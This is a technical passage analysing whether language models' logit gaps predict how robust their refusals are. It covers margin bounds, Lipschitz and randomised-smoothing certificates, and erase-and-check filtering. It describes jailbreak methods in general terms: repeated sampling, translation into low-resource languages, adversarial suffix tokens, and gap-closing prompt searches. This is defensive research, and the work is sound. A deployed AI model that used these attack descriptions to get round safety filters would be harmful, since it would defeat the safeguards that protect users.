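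So normalised margins can be informative when we compare one network or task with another, but the bounds are far too loose to serve as guarantees for large networks. The product of spectral norms is a worst case in which every layer's input points in the direction that layer stretches most. If each layer could stretch a vector by up to a factor of 3, the product would be 243 for five layers and about $10^{38}$ for eighty. The complexity term falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so no conceivable amount of training data would compensate. An error limit above 100% is called vacuous, because it rules nothing out. The theorem also covers only networks that alternate weight matrices with fixed functions. The attention layers of a language model don't have that form, because they multiply internal values by one another.

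A loose bound could still be useful if it rose and fell with the true error, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that bounds can rise while the error falls. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits with training sets of different sizes, stopping each time when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so it's the same kind of quantity as the logit gap. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the spectral bounds rose by a factor of nearly 5 because the norms of the weights grew with the amount of data. The bounds behaved better with larger batches (more examples per training step). The raw margin was held at 10 throughout while the test error changed a great deal, so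 a margin of 10 was a poor predictor of the error.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained over 10,000 image classifiers and tested how well more than 40 complexity measures predicted each network's performance on new data. Many of the measures based on norms predicted it poorly, and some tended to rank worse-performing networks above better ones.

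Nagarajan and Kolter trace the trouble to the method of proof. Most such bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires training error and true error to be close for every function in the class at once. They constructed cases, including one with a linear classifier, where the trained classifier has a very small error $\epsilon$ on new data, yet any two-sided bound of this type is at least about $1 - \epsilon$. This holds even if the class contains only the low-error classifiers that training actually produces. They attribute this to a learned boundary that is simple on the large scale but has microscopic irregularities. These seldom affect a new example, but a worst-case bound must fully account for them. The result does not cover training with explicit limits on the weights, such as weight decay, where uniform convergence might still work.

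A vacuous margin bound therefore cannot show that a network will do well, but it is not evidence that the network will do badly. Several waves of new bounds have not settled when and why large networks generalise. In July 2026, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, in *Mathematics of Data Science*, still described bounds based on Rademacher complexity as often vacuous for such networks, and listed this problem among the central open questions of learning theory.

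### Bounds for preference training

Language models learn much of their refusal behaviour from training on pairs of responses. Two recent papers prove bounds for this kind of training, and both concern how the pairs are ranked.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, give each training pair its own target margin, so that a strong preference demands a bigger difference in reward than a weak one. The reward is a score for how good a response is. For rewards that are linear in some fixed set of features, they prove that

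$$P(\text{wrong order}) \;\le\; \frac{\hat{L}}{\ln 2} \;+\; \frac{2\Lambda R}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{t_i^2}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the chance that the reward ranks the worse of two new responses at least as high as the better one. On the right, $t_i$ is the target margin for pair $i$, and $\hat{L}$ is the average training loss, which is high when the rewards fall short of their targets.

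If all the targets equal $\gamma$, the complexity term reduces to $2\Lambda R/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$, the same as for an ordinary linear classifier, and is again 0.2 in the worked example. Small targets increase the term sharply because the formula squares them. If half of the 10,000 pairs had a target of 1 and the other half a target of 0.1, the term would be 1.42, making the bound vacuous. In the loss term, a pair that exactly meets its target still adds a loss of $\ln 2$, which counts as a full error after dividing by $\ln 2$. A pair has to beat its target by 3 before its contribution falls to 0.07.

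Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on response pairs without a separate reward model. They got the target margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, and used two methods to choose which preferences to compare. Iterative sampling represented every preference equally, so weak preferences with small margins were common, while random sampling favoured strong ones.

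| Llama-3.2-3B trained with | Accuracy on the test split of the training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 76.7 |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 78.9 |

Iterative sampling led by almost nine points on familiar data but lost that lead on RewardBench, a separate collection of tests for picking the better of two responses. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the complexity term, which is smaller for random sampling, and suggest that its effect is stronger when the test data differ from the training data. But the theorem doesn't support that reading, because it applies only when the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Iterative sampling, which has the larger complexity term, did better on the test that came closest to meeting this condition. Chittepu and colleagues also say that the linear theory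 offers intuition for their results but no direct guarantee.

In October 2026 Wills, Li and colleagues, in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, extended the theory to neural networks with scores clipped to a fixed range. Their bound contains no margin threshold. It limits the shortfall in what they call contextual preference accuracy, which is how often training has made the preferred response more probable relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. In the terms used here, that is how often the reward margin has the right sign on new pairs. The shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most

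$$\sqrt{2\,(\text{approximation} + \text{inconsistency} + \text{complexity} + \text{sampling})}$$

The approximation part shrinks as the network gets larger, and the sampling part shrinks with more data. The complexity part is eight times the Rademacher complexity of the clipped scores.

The inconsistency is in the preferences themselves. DPO gives each response a single score and predicts people's choices from the differences between scores. Suppose people prefer A to B, and B to C, each with log-odds of 1 (about 73% of the time). The scores then imply log-odds of 2 for A over C. If the true value is 1, no set of scores fits all three preferences exactly, and a larger network or more data won't help. Wills and colleagues square this mismatch, average it over triples of responses and divide by 24. An average squared mismatch of 1 would by itself allow a shortfall of 29 percentage points,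 even though a model could still rank all three responses in the example correctly.

The bound requires a lot of data because of the square root. To guarantee a shortfall of at most five points, the sum inside the brackets must be no more than 0.00125. With scores clipped between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, it would take about 21 million preference pairs to get the sampling part alone that low.

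Even a tight bound of this kind would not guarantee refusal, because a reward margin can be positive while the harmful answer remains more probable. If the harmful answer was 100 times as likely as a refusal before training and is 10 times as likely afterward, the pair counts as correct. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses in a pair can also become less likely while their ratio shifts toward the refusal. The model then writes other responses more often, and the bound doesn't cover whether those are harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' bound also covers only how a reward model ranks responses. Even if the reward model always ranks a refusal above a harmful answer, a language model may not refuse.

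### Prompts that an attacker chooses

All of these bounds require new examples to come from the same source as the training examples. They also require the training examples to be independent, which safety data may not be. If 10,000 training prompts consisted of 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, the effective number of examples could be closer to 100. In the linear example, that would raise the complexity term from 0.2 to 2.

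The requirement of a common source is a bigger problem for jailbreaks, because an error rate is an average over that source and an attacker has no reason to sample from it. If a model wrongly complies with 1% of harmful prompts, those prompts may form a recognisable group, and an attacker who finds that group will succeed every time. More generally, if an attacker's source makes no set of prompts more than $k$ times as likely as the training source does, the error rate on the attacker's prompts can be up to $k$ times as high. A guarantee of at most 1% error therefore allows failure on every prompt once $k$ reaches 100. If a jailbreak uses a format that never occurs in the training source, no finite $k$ exists and the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate on that jailbreak.

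Someone who keeps trying can succeed even without choosing prompts cleverly. If each attempt is an independent draw from the ordinary source and the model fails on 1% of them, the probability of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and above 99% in 500.

Even without an attacker, a sound guarantee may not hold for prompts from a different source. If the 100 English prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused in *SomaliBench Eval* were a random sample from a larger English pool, we could be 95% confident that the model's failure rate on that pool is below 3%. That limit would not apply to the Somali versions, which the model failed to refuse 93% of the time.

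Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar limit in older Claude models. Training the models directly on cases like those in a particular test improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. The study measured behaviour rather than margins, but the theory allows this result, since good results on one source of prompts put no limit on errors elsewhere. When the researchers instead trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Margin bounds would not have predicted that success either, because the advice and the test were different kinds of prompt.

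## Does a wide gap mean a prompt must change more before the model gives in?

Margin bounds limit a model's average error on prompts from a familiar source. An attacker starts with one harmful prompt and keeps altering it until the model complies. The smallest alteration that works is called the input margin. With a logit gap of 12, the score has to fall by 12 before compliance can overtake refusal, but the size of the alteration needed also depends on how fast the score changes with the prompt.

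### The basic guarantee

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the gap is the most that the gap can change per unit of change in the prompt:

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

where $d$ is some measure of the distance between two prompts. Suppose that refusal leads on the prompt $x$, so $g(x)$ is positive. Changing $x$ to $x'$ can lower the gap by at most $L \cdot d(x, x')$, so

$$g(x') \ge g(x) - L \cdot d(x, x')$$

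The right side stays above zero as long as the distance is less than $g(x)/L$, so no change smaller than that can flip the decision. Researchers call this kind of proof a certificate and the distance it covers the certified radius.

Here are two invented models with the same harmful prompt:

| | Gap | Lipschitz constant | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 100 | 0.12 |
| Model B | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |

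B's refusal is certain to survive changes more than three times as large as those A's is certain to survive, even though A has a much wider gap. A's top refusing word is about 163,000 times as probable as its top complying word, compared with 7.4 times for B. Halving the temperature would double both the gap and the constant $L$, leaving the radius unchanged, so $g(x)/L$ is a normalised margin.

The certified radius is a lower limit on the input margin. $L$ is the fastest rate of change anywhere, and the gap may change much more slowly near this prompt, so A might withstand a change of 0.5. A successful attack gives an upper limit. If someone finds a change of size 0.7 that makes the model comply, the input margin is at most 0.7. The true value lies between the two limits, which can be far apart.

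Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, saw the same pattern in two small image classifiers. Both classified about 45% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but the upper limits on their Lipschitz constants were 15.2 and about 7,619. On unaltered photographs, the network with the higher limit gave the correct class a higher probability on average, but that probability dropped sharply once the researchers altered the photographs to cause mistakes. The other network's probability started lower but fell slowly, and that network classified more photographs correctly when the alterations were large.

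### Bounding the constant for a transformer

For simple networks, the product of spectral norms that Bartlett and colleagues used is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant. Computing the exact constant is intractable even for these networks. Large language models are transformers, which are built around attention layers. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that a standard attention layer has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

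An attention layer replaces the vector at each position in the text with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between the vectors, so changing one vector also changes the weights. Kim and colleagues' proof works even when each vector is a single number. Take three positions holding 0, $s$ and $-s$, and set the layer's own parameters to 1. The position holding 0 weights all three equally, so its output is their mean, 0. Raise it to a tiny number $\epsilon$, and the weights tilt towards $s$ and away from $-s$. The output becomes approximately

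$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1 + 2s^2)}{3}$$

When $s$ is 1, the output changes as fast as the input. When $s$ is 10, it changes 67 times as fast, and when $s$ is 100, it changes 6,667 times as fast. Because $s$ can be arbitrarily large, the rate has no upper limit.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the inputs stay within a limited range, where attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. That constant may still be too large to be useful. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the upper limit on it grows with both the size of the inputs and the length of the text. Kim and colleagues designed a version of attention that uses squared distances instead of dot products and has a finite constant for inputs of any size. Their upper limit on that constant still grows roughly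 as $\sqrt{N} \log N$, where $N$ is the number of positions, so going from 100 tokens to 10,000 raises the limit about 20-fold for one layer.

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers while keeping the limit low throughout. With a limit below 10, a model with 145 million parameters correctly predicted 21.2% of the tokens in new internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the limit rise to $10^{264}$. With that limit, a gap of 15 would certify a refusal only against changes smaller than about $10^{-263}$, which is too small to be useful. A certificate has to use the limit that researchers can prove, even though this one almost certainly overstates how sensitive the model is. The model's largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

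Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled Lipschitz certificates for image classifiers to networks with a billion parameters. For transformers, the October 2026 survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) found none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. There is some encouragement from theory. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, proved that a family of transformers with a limited constant by design can approximate any function in a class that obeys the same kind of limit, however many tokens the input has. Whether a good language model belongs to that class is a separate question. (Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, avoids the need to know the network's constant.)

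### What is a small change to a prompt?

All of these constants measure change in vectors, but users type text, so a certificate for text must use a distance between texts. If the nearest other token's vector is 0.5 away, Model B's certified radius of 0.4 covers no prompt that a user could type except the original.

One possible measure of how much a prompt has changed is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the largest shift in a model's output after a single edit as the counterpart of the Lipschitz constant. If no single edit to any prompt could move the gap by more than 4, a gap of 12 could not close in two edits. The limit has to hold for every intermediate prompt as well. The paper also shows that a uniform limit of this kind is enough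 for robustness, while high overall robustness implies only that sensitivity is low on average, so an attacker will look for prompts where it is high.

Checking the edits one by one soon becomes impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 4.1 million versions that are one edit away. A determined researcher could test all of these for a few prompts, but there are several trillion versions two edits away.

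A more basic problem is that one edit can change what a prompt asks for. Consider a harmful prompt and a harmless one at a distance $d$ from each other, and a model that decides both correctly, with signed margins $m_1$ and $m_2$. The gap must change by $m_1 + m_2$ over that distance, so

$$L \ge \frac{m_1 + m_2}{d}$$

and the two certified radii, $m_1/L$ and $m_2/L$, can add up to at most $d$. If the signed margins are 3 and 3 and the prompts are 0.5 apart, $L$ is at least 12 and neither radius can exceed 0.25. Widening both gaps doesn't help, because $L$ has to rise with them. If a single word separates the prompts, a model that handles both correctly cannot resist every one-word change, and nobody should want it to. The useful guarantee would cover only changes that leave the request harmful.

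That suggests measuring distance by meaning. A common method uses a separate network, a sentence encoder, to turn each prompt into a vector, and then compares the vectors' directions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* checked its translations this way, by translating each prompt back into English and comparing it with the original. On a scale where 100 means the same direction, harmful prompts averaged 95 after a round trip through German and 92 through Amharic. Yet Qwen refused only 4.4% of the harmful prompts in Amharic, compared with 85.6% across ten languages with plentiful training text. The Amharic prompts were very close to the originals in meaning but far from them in edit distance, because translation had replaced nearly every token. An input margin, and any ranking of prompts by input margin, therefore depends on which distance a researcher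 picks.

### Margin consistency

Developers could make good use of a weaker property than a certificate. They might be content to know which refusals are the most fragile, without knowing how large a change each one can withstand. Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

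$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the input margin and $d_{\text{out}}$ is the logit margin, the lead of the top class over the runner-up.

They proved that this property is necessary and sufficient for a simple warning rule to work. Suppose a developer calls an input fragile if its input margin is at most $\epsilon$, and flags inputs whose logit margin falls below some cut-off. If the model is margin-consistent, then for every $\epsilon$ there is a cut-off that flags all the fragile inputs and no others, because both margins rank the inputs in the same order. Now suppose the rankings disagree about one pair: prompt A has a logit margin of 3 and an input margin of 5, while prompt B has a logit margin of 8 and an input margin of 1. With $\epsilon$ set to 2, only B is fragile, but any cut-off high enough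 to flag B also flags A, so no cut-off works perfectly for that $\epsilon$.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to cause mistakes. They couldn't compute exact input margins, so they estimated them with an attack that searches for the smallest successful alteration to each of 10,000 test images. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none.

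| Classifiers | Rank correlation | Robust images wrongly flagged when catching 95% of fragile ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of the 32 | 0.68 or higher | 12 to 33% |
| First exception | 0.28 | 83% |
| Second exception | 0.43 | 83% |

The highest correlation was 0.86, which means the two margins put about 93% of pairs in the same order. For the classifier with a correlation of 0.28, they put 64% of pairs in the same order.

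Both exceptions had been trained to maximise input margins, and this didn't make them weak. The second resisted attacks on 63.9% of images, the third-best result among the 19 classifiers for CIFAR-10. So a network can be harder to fool than most even when its logit margins are a poor guide to which images fool it most easily. This matters for any attempt to widen margins deliberately, including training that enlarges feature margins. The networks' internal representations still held some of the missing information. When the researchers trained a small additional network to estimate input margins from the representations of 5,000 images, the correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62.

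A small Lipschitz constant does not produce margin consistency either. It implies only that $d_{\text{out}} \le L \cdot d_{\text{in}}$, which sets an upper bound on the logit margin but no lower bound. If $L$ is 10, an input at a distance of 1 from the boundary can have a logit margin of up to 10, and an input at a distance of 2 can have one of up to 20. The first could therefore have a logit margin of 9 and the second a logit margin of 4, which would rank them in the wrong order. For consistency, the logit margin would also have to rise reliably with distance. Ngnawé and colleagues suspect that this happens when a network roughly preserves distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary.

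They also warn that long training may erase the link. When a classifier is trained well past the point where it stops making errors on its training data, its internal representations of the examples in each class tend to cluster tightly around the class average. If safety training pulled all harmful prompts into one tight cluster, their gaps would be wide and nearly equal, so measuring them would be little help in identifying fragile refusals.

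### Logit pairing

In image recognition, a method that shaped logits appeared to make networks robust but then failed under a stronger test. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to adversarial training that grew with the difference between a network's logits for a photograph and for an altered copy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 27.9%. They also tried two methods that take less computation and need no altered images. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of two randomly chosen photographs, which usually show different things, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. To the researchers' surprise, clean logit pairing seemed to give high robustness on small images of digits, even though the method involves no attacks.

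Their ImageNet attacks searched for at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, let the search run for up to 1,000 steps, with the same limit on how much each photograph could change. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the wrong answer that the attack was aiming for 98.6% of the time. The penalty had made the surface that the search follows bumpier, so the search took longer to reach an alteration that worked. The alteration had been within range all along. (Engstrom and colleagues tested the models that the original team had released. The team replied that its published figures came from other, unreleased models.)

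Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also concluded that clean pairing and squeezing only made the search harder. They thought the adversarial version might give some real protection, though much less than the original paper reported. Consistent with this, Ngnawé and colleagues later tested networks on CIFAR-10 with a stronger set of attacks and found that one trained with adversarial logit pairing withstood attacks on 40.2% of images, compared with 36.9% for a network of the same design with standard adversarial training.

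The same ambiguity would arise if a developer widened a language model's logit gap and then found that a fixed set of jailbreaks worked less often. Either the prompts now need larger changes, or those jailbreaks have become worse at finding the changes that work. Only a stronger search for those changes can distinguish between the two explanations.

### The evidence on refusals

Some studies of language models bear on this question, though none measures both margins. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested whether models treat rewordings of a request alike. The researchers drew 2,000 harmless prompts from test sets for over-refusal and generated five rewordings of each, keeping those that passed checks on meaning and harmlessness. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts (some 500). For every refused prompt, the researchers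 found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and scored how differently the model processed them. They classed 40.9% of Mistral's refusals (about 204) as severely inconsistent, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's (about 2).

So two models can refuse equally often and differ greatly in how their refusals relate to nearby answers. However, half of the score's weight goes to differences in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a prompt's words are under the model. Another large part rises as the tokens of the two prompts become less alike, whereas a refusal is fragile when a small difference can overturn it. The score therefore does not measure distance to the boundary. Anonto and colleagues also used only harmless prompts and did not measure logit gaps.

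*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* does report margins for individual prompts, but they belong to its separate classifier, which reads the language model's internal state. When this classifier labels a prompt as harmful, the method pushes the internal state in a direction associated with harm, which should trigger a refusal. When it labels a prompt as harmless, the method removes that direction. The average distances from the classifier's threshold, which are comparable only within a model, were smaller for the prompts that came out wrong:

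| Prompts | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, newly refused | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Harmful, still answered | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Harmless, newly refused | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Harmless, still answered | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.12 |

But these are absolute distances, so a harmful prompt that was misclassified as harmless with high confidence also counts as far away. And the experiment changed the model's internal state rather than the prompts.

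Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring how far a decision is from flipping. The researchers pushed Qwen's internal state towards harm by increasing amounts and recorded how often it refused. Harmful prompts in languages with little training text needed a larger push to reach their highest refusal rate than those in languages with plenty. The size of that push is a feature margin in the reverse direction, from answering to refusing, but it describes groups of languages, not single prompts.

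In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how differently a model's internal state develops in jailbreak conversations compared with ordinary ones and ones that end in an ideal refusal. Safety rankings of more than 40 models based on this difference largely agreed with rankings from over 20 kinds of simulated attack, and took less than 1% of the resources to produce. They also tracked how strongly the model's next-word probabilities favoured refusal-related words. During a jailbreak, this measure correlated positively with the internal difference, at 0.54 to 0.70 depending on the layers.

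That would help a developer choose between two models, but margin consistency concerns the order of prompts within one model. Suppose one model has gaps of 10 and 12 on two prompts, with input margins of 6 and 5. Another has gaps of 2 and 4, with input margins of 2 and 1. The first model has wider gaps and is more robust, yet in both models the prompt with the wider gap is easier to flip.

Attack success can correlate with the closing of the gap even if wider gaps don't require larger changes to the prompt. Li and Liu's attack keeps only additions to a prompt that close the gap, so the gap will nearly always have closed when the attack works. Their result shows that driving the gap below zero can be enough to obtain a harmful answer. It does not show that refusals with wider gaps needed larger changes, or that another kind of attack would have to close the gap at all. Park and colleagues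 didn't select their jailbreaks this way, but they measured the scores after the jailbreak had altered the prompt, so their results don't show whether the original gap predicted how much the prompt had to change.

### A direct test

None of these studies tests margin consistency for refusal, and Ngnawé and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers. A direct test would need a measure of distance between prompts, chosen in advance, and a check that each altered prompt still contains the same harmful request. Without that check, the nearest prompt that the model answers will often be a harmless one that it should answer.

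Researchers would measure the gap on each unaltered prompt, using one model and one word list, and then search for the smallest alteration that makes the model comply. They should not use the gap to guide the search, for the same reason that Li and Liu's attack is weak evidence. The search should also be strong, and the history of logit pairing suggests running several kinds of search for a long time and keeping the smallest alteration that any of them finds. Some refusals would probably survive every attempt. The analysis should keep these prompts and rank them together as needing the largest alterations, because they ought to have the widest gaps.

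If distance is counted in edits and most refusals flip after one, two or three, many pairs will tie, leaving little ranking to compare. A distance based on meaning would produce fewer ties, but its ranking would depend on the sentence encoder. The subject of the prompts could also create a misleading correlation. For example, requests about weapons might have both wide gaps and large input margins, while requests about insults have neither. The overall correlation would then be high even if the gap did not predict which weapons requests flip after small changes. Comparing prompts on the same subject would avoid this problem.

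The test would also have to include models trained to have wide gaps. In the image experiments, the link was weakest in the two classifiers whose training targeted the margin, so a link found in an ordinary model might not hold in one trained for a wide gap.

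## What can certified-robustness methods guarantee against jailbreaks?

The Lipschitz guarantee requires a provable limit on how fast a network's scores can change, but the limits researchers can prove for large transformers are too loose to use. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote. Two slightly different inputs produce much the same copies, so a small change to the input can swing only a limited share of the votes. A large majority therefore guarantees that the decision will survive changes up to a certain size, regardless of how the network works internally.

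### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact form of this guarantee for image classifiers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the votes for each class.
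3. From the counts, work out a lower limit $p_A$ on the top class's true share of the vote and an upper limit $p_B$ on the runner-up's share.
4. Convert the two shares into a certified radius:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 maps to 0, 0.99 to 2.33, and 0.01 to −2.33. With noise of 0.5 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. No change to the image shorter than that can alter the result of the vote.

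Moving the image by a distance $d$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. The proof considers the worst case, a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, because its votes drop fastest. For that classifier, a share of 0.99 falls to 0.5 after a move of 2.33 standard deviations, which is a distance of 1.16 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. Every other classifier with the same vote shares keeps its majority for at least that distance. The formula can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier, because the flat-boundary classifier's prediction flips just beyond the radius.

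For a flat boundary, the vote shares give the exact geometric margin. In the opening section's example, the point (1, 1) lies 0.4 from the line. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a copy crosses the line only if it moves more than 0.8 standard deviations towards it, so 78.8% of copies vote for the right class. Putting 0.788 and 0.212 into the formula gives 0.4.

In this method, the margin is the vote share rather than the logit gap. Each altered copy of the prompt counts as one vote, whether refusal leads by 0.1 or by 12. Doubling all the logits therefore doesn't change the vote share under greedy decoding, so the margin is already normalised. A model with a logit gap of 12 on a harmful prompt might still lose that lead on half of the altered copies, and it would then get no certificate.

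The guarantee applies only to the answer chosen by vote, so a defender who computes a certificate and then answers with a single run of the model has no guarantee. Certifying a large radius also requires many votes. If 100 copies all give the same answer, a defender can be 99.9% confident only that the true share of copies giving that answer is above 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75 at noise of 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to only 1.9, even for a point 4 units from the boundary.

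Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. The method abstains when the vote is too close. More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise. At a noise level of 0.25, the vote was right on 67% of unaltered photographs and provably right on 49% for any change within a radius of 0.5. At a noise level of 1, it was right on 44% of unaltered photographs and provably right on 12% for any change within a radius of 3.

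### Keeping a few tokens

Noise of this kind suits pixels, but a prompt is a string of tokens, and a fractional change to a token has no meaning to a user. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) develops a version in which each copy keeps a random subset of the input and blanks out the rest. The radius is the number of positions an attacker may change. The paper states the method for pixels, and the same argument covers tokens.

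Take a prompt of 100 tokens, keep 10 in each copy, and let an attacker replace $r$ tokens with anything at all. A copy that happens to contain none of the replaced tokens is identical to a copy of the original prompt, so the model votes the same way on it. The chance of drawing such a clean copy is

$$\rho = \frac{\binom{100-r}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

where the brackets count the ways to choose 10 tokens from those available. For $r = 5$ this is 0.58. In the worst case, every copy that contains a replaced token switches its vote, so the attacker can take at most a share of $1 - \rho$ away from refusal. The refusal stands if its original vote share minus $1 - \rho$ is still above one half.

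With a refusal vote of 99% and six replaced tokens, $\rho$ is 0.522, and refusal keeps at least 0.99 − 0.478 = 0.512 of the votes. With seven, $\rho$ is 0.467 and the guaranteed share falls to 0.457, which is less than half, so the certificate covers six replaced tokens. It would also cover six if the vote were unanimous, and four if the vote were 90%.

The number of tokens kept makes a much larger difference:

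| Tokens kept out of 100 | Replacements certified at a 99% refusal vote |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 30 | 1 |
| 50 or more | 0 |

When each copy keeps half of the prompt, a single replaced token appears in half of the copies, which can be enough to overturn a unanimous vote. Longer prompts don't help if the share of tokens kept stays the same. Keeping a tenth of the tokens certifies the result against up to six replacements, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 10,000.

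So the model has to decide whether a request is harmful after seeing only a small part of it. This can work for some tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that on this task an earlier method, RanMASK, was 96.2% accurate with 40% of the words hidden, and its median certificate covered one changed word. With 90% hidden, accuracy was still 91.1% and the median certificate covered five. Many words in an article indicate its topic, but whether a request is harmful may depend on one or two. Harmful requests can also be short. AdvBench prompts average about 16 tokens, and certifying two replacements in a prompt of that length would mean keeping at most four tokens in each masked copy, if 99% of the copies gave the same answer.

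Besides replacing tokens, an attacker can add or delete them, which shifts the position of every token that follows. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion as the noise, at a rate that can adapt, and *CluCERT* (2025) adds a denoising step to smoothing for language models. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends certificates to inputs changed in several ways at once.

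### Erase-and-check

A defence against jailbreaks needs a guarantee only for harmful prompts, because nobody gains by making a harmless prompt look harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the vote with a stricter rule. Its method, erase-and-check, places a safety filter in front of the language model. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. The defender erases one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the defender rejects the prompt.

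The proof takes one line. If the attacker added six tokens, the version with six tokens erased is the original harmful prompt, so the method catches the altered prompt whenever the filter catches the original. Written for a harmful prompt $P$ and added text $a$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$P(\text{reject } P + a) \;\ge\; P(\text{filter flags } P)$$

The defender can compute the certificate from the filter's accuracy on ordinary harmful prompts, without testing any attacked ones. A filter built from Llama 2 flagged 92% of the AdvBench prompts. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained on 400 of those prompts, flagged all of the other 120. These rates, 92% and 100%, are the certified detection rates for every attack the certificate covers, including attacks not yet invented.

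The certificate holds against any attacker who stays within its limits on the number and placement of added tokens. But it doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter fails to recognize. The 8% of prompts that the Llama 2 filter missed may get through without any attack, and an attacker can choose those. Even the perfect score on 120 prompts shows only that the miss rate is below about 2.5%, at 95% confidence, for prompts from the same source.

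The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 30-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, the number of shortened versions to check is:

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 20 |
| In one block anywhere | 410 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 1.05 billion |

With the small classifier on one data-centre processor, checking a prompt for two scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds on average, while checking for six took 28 seconds.

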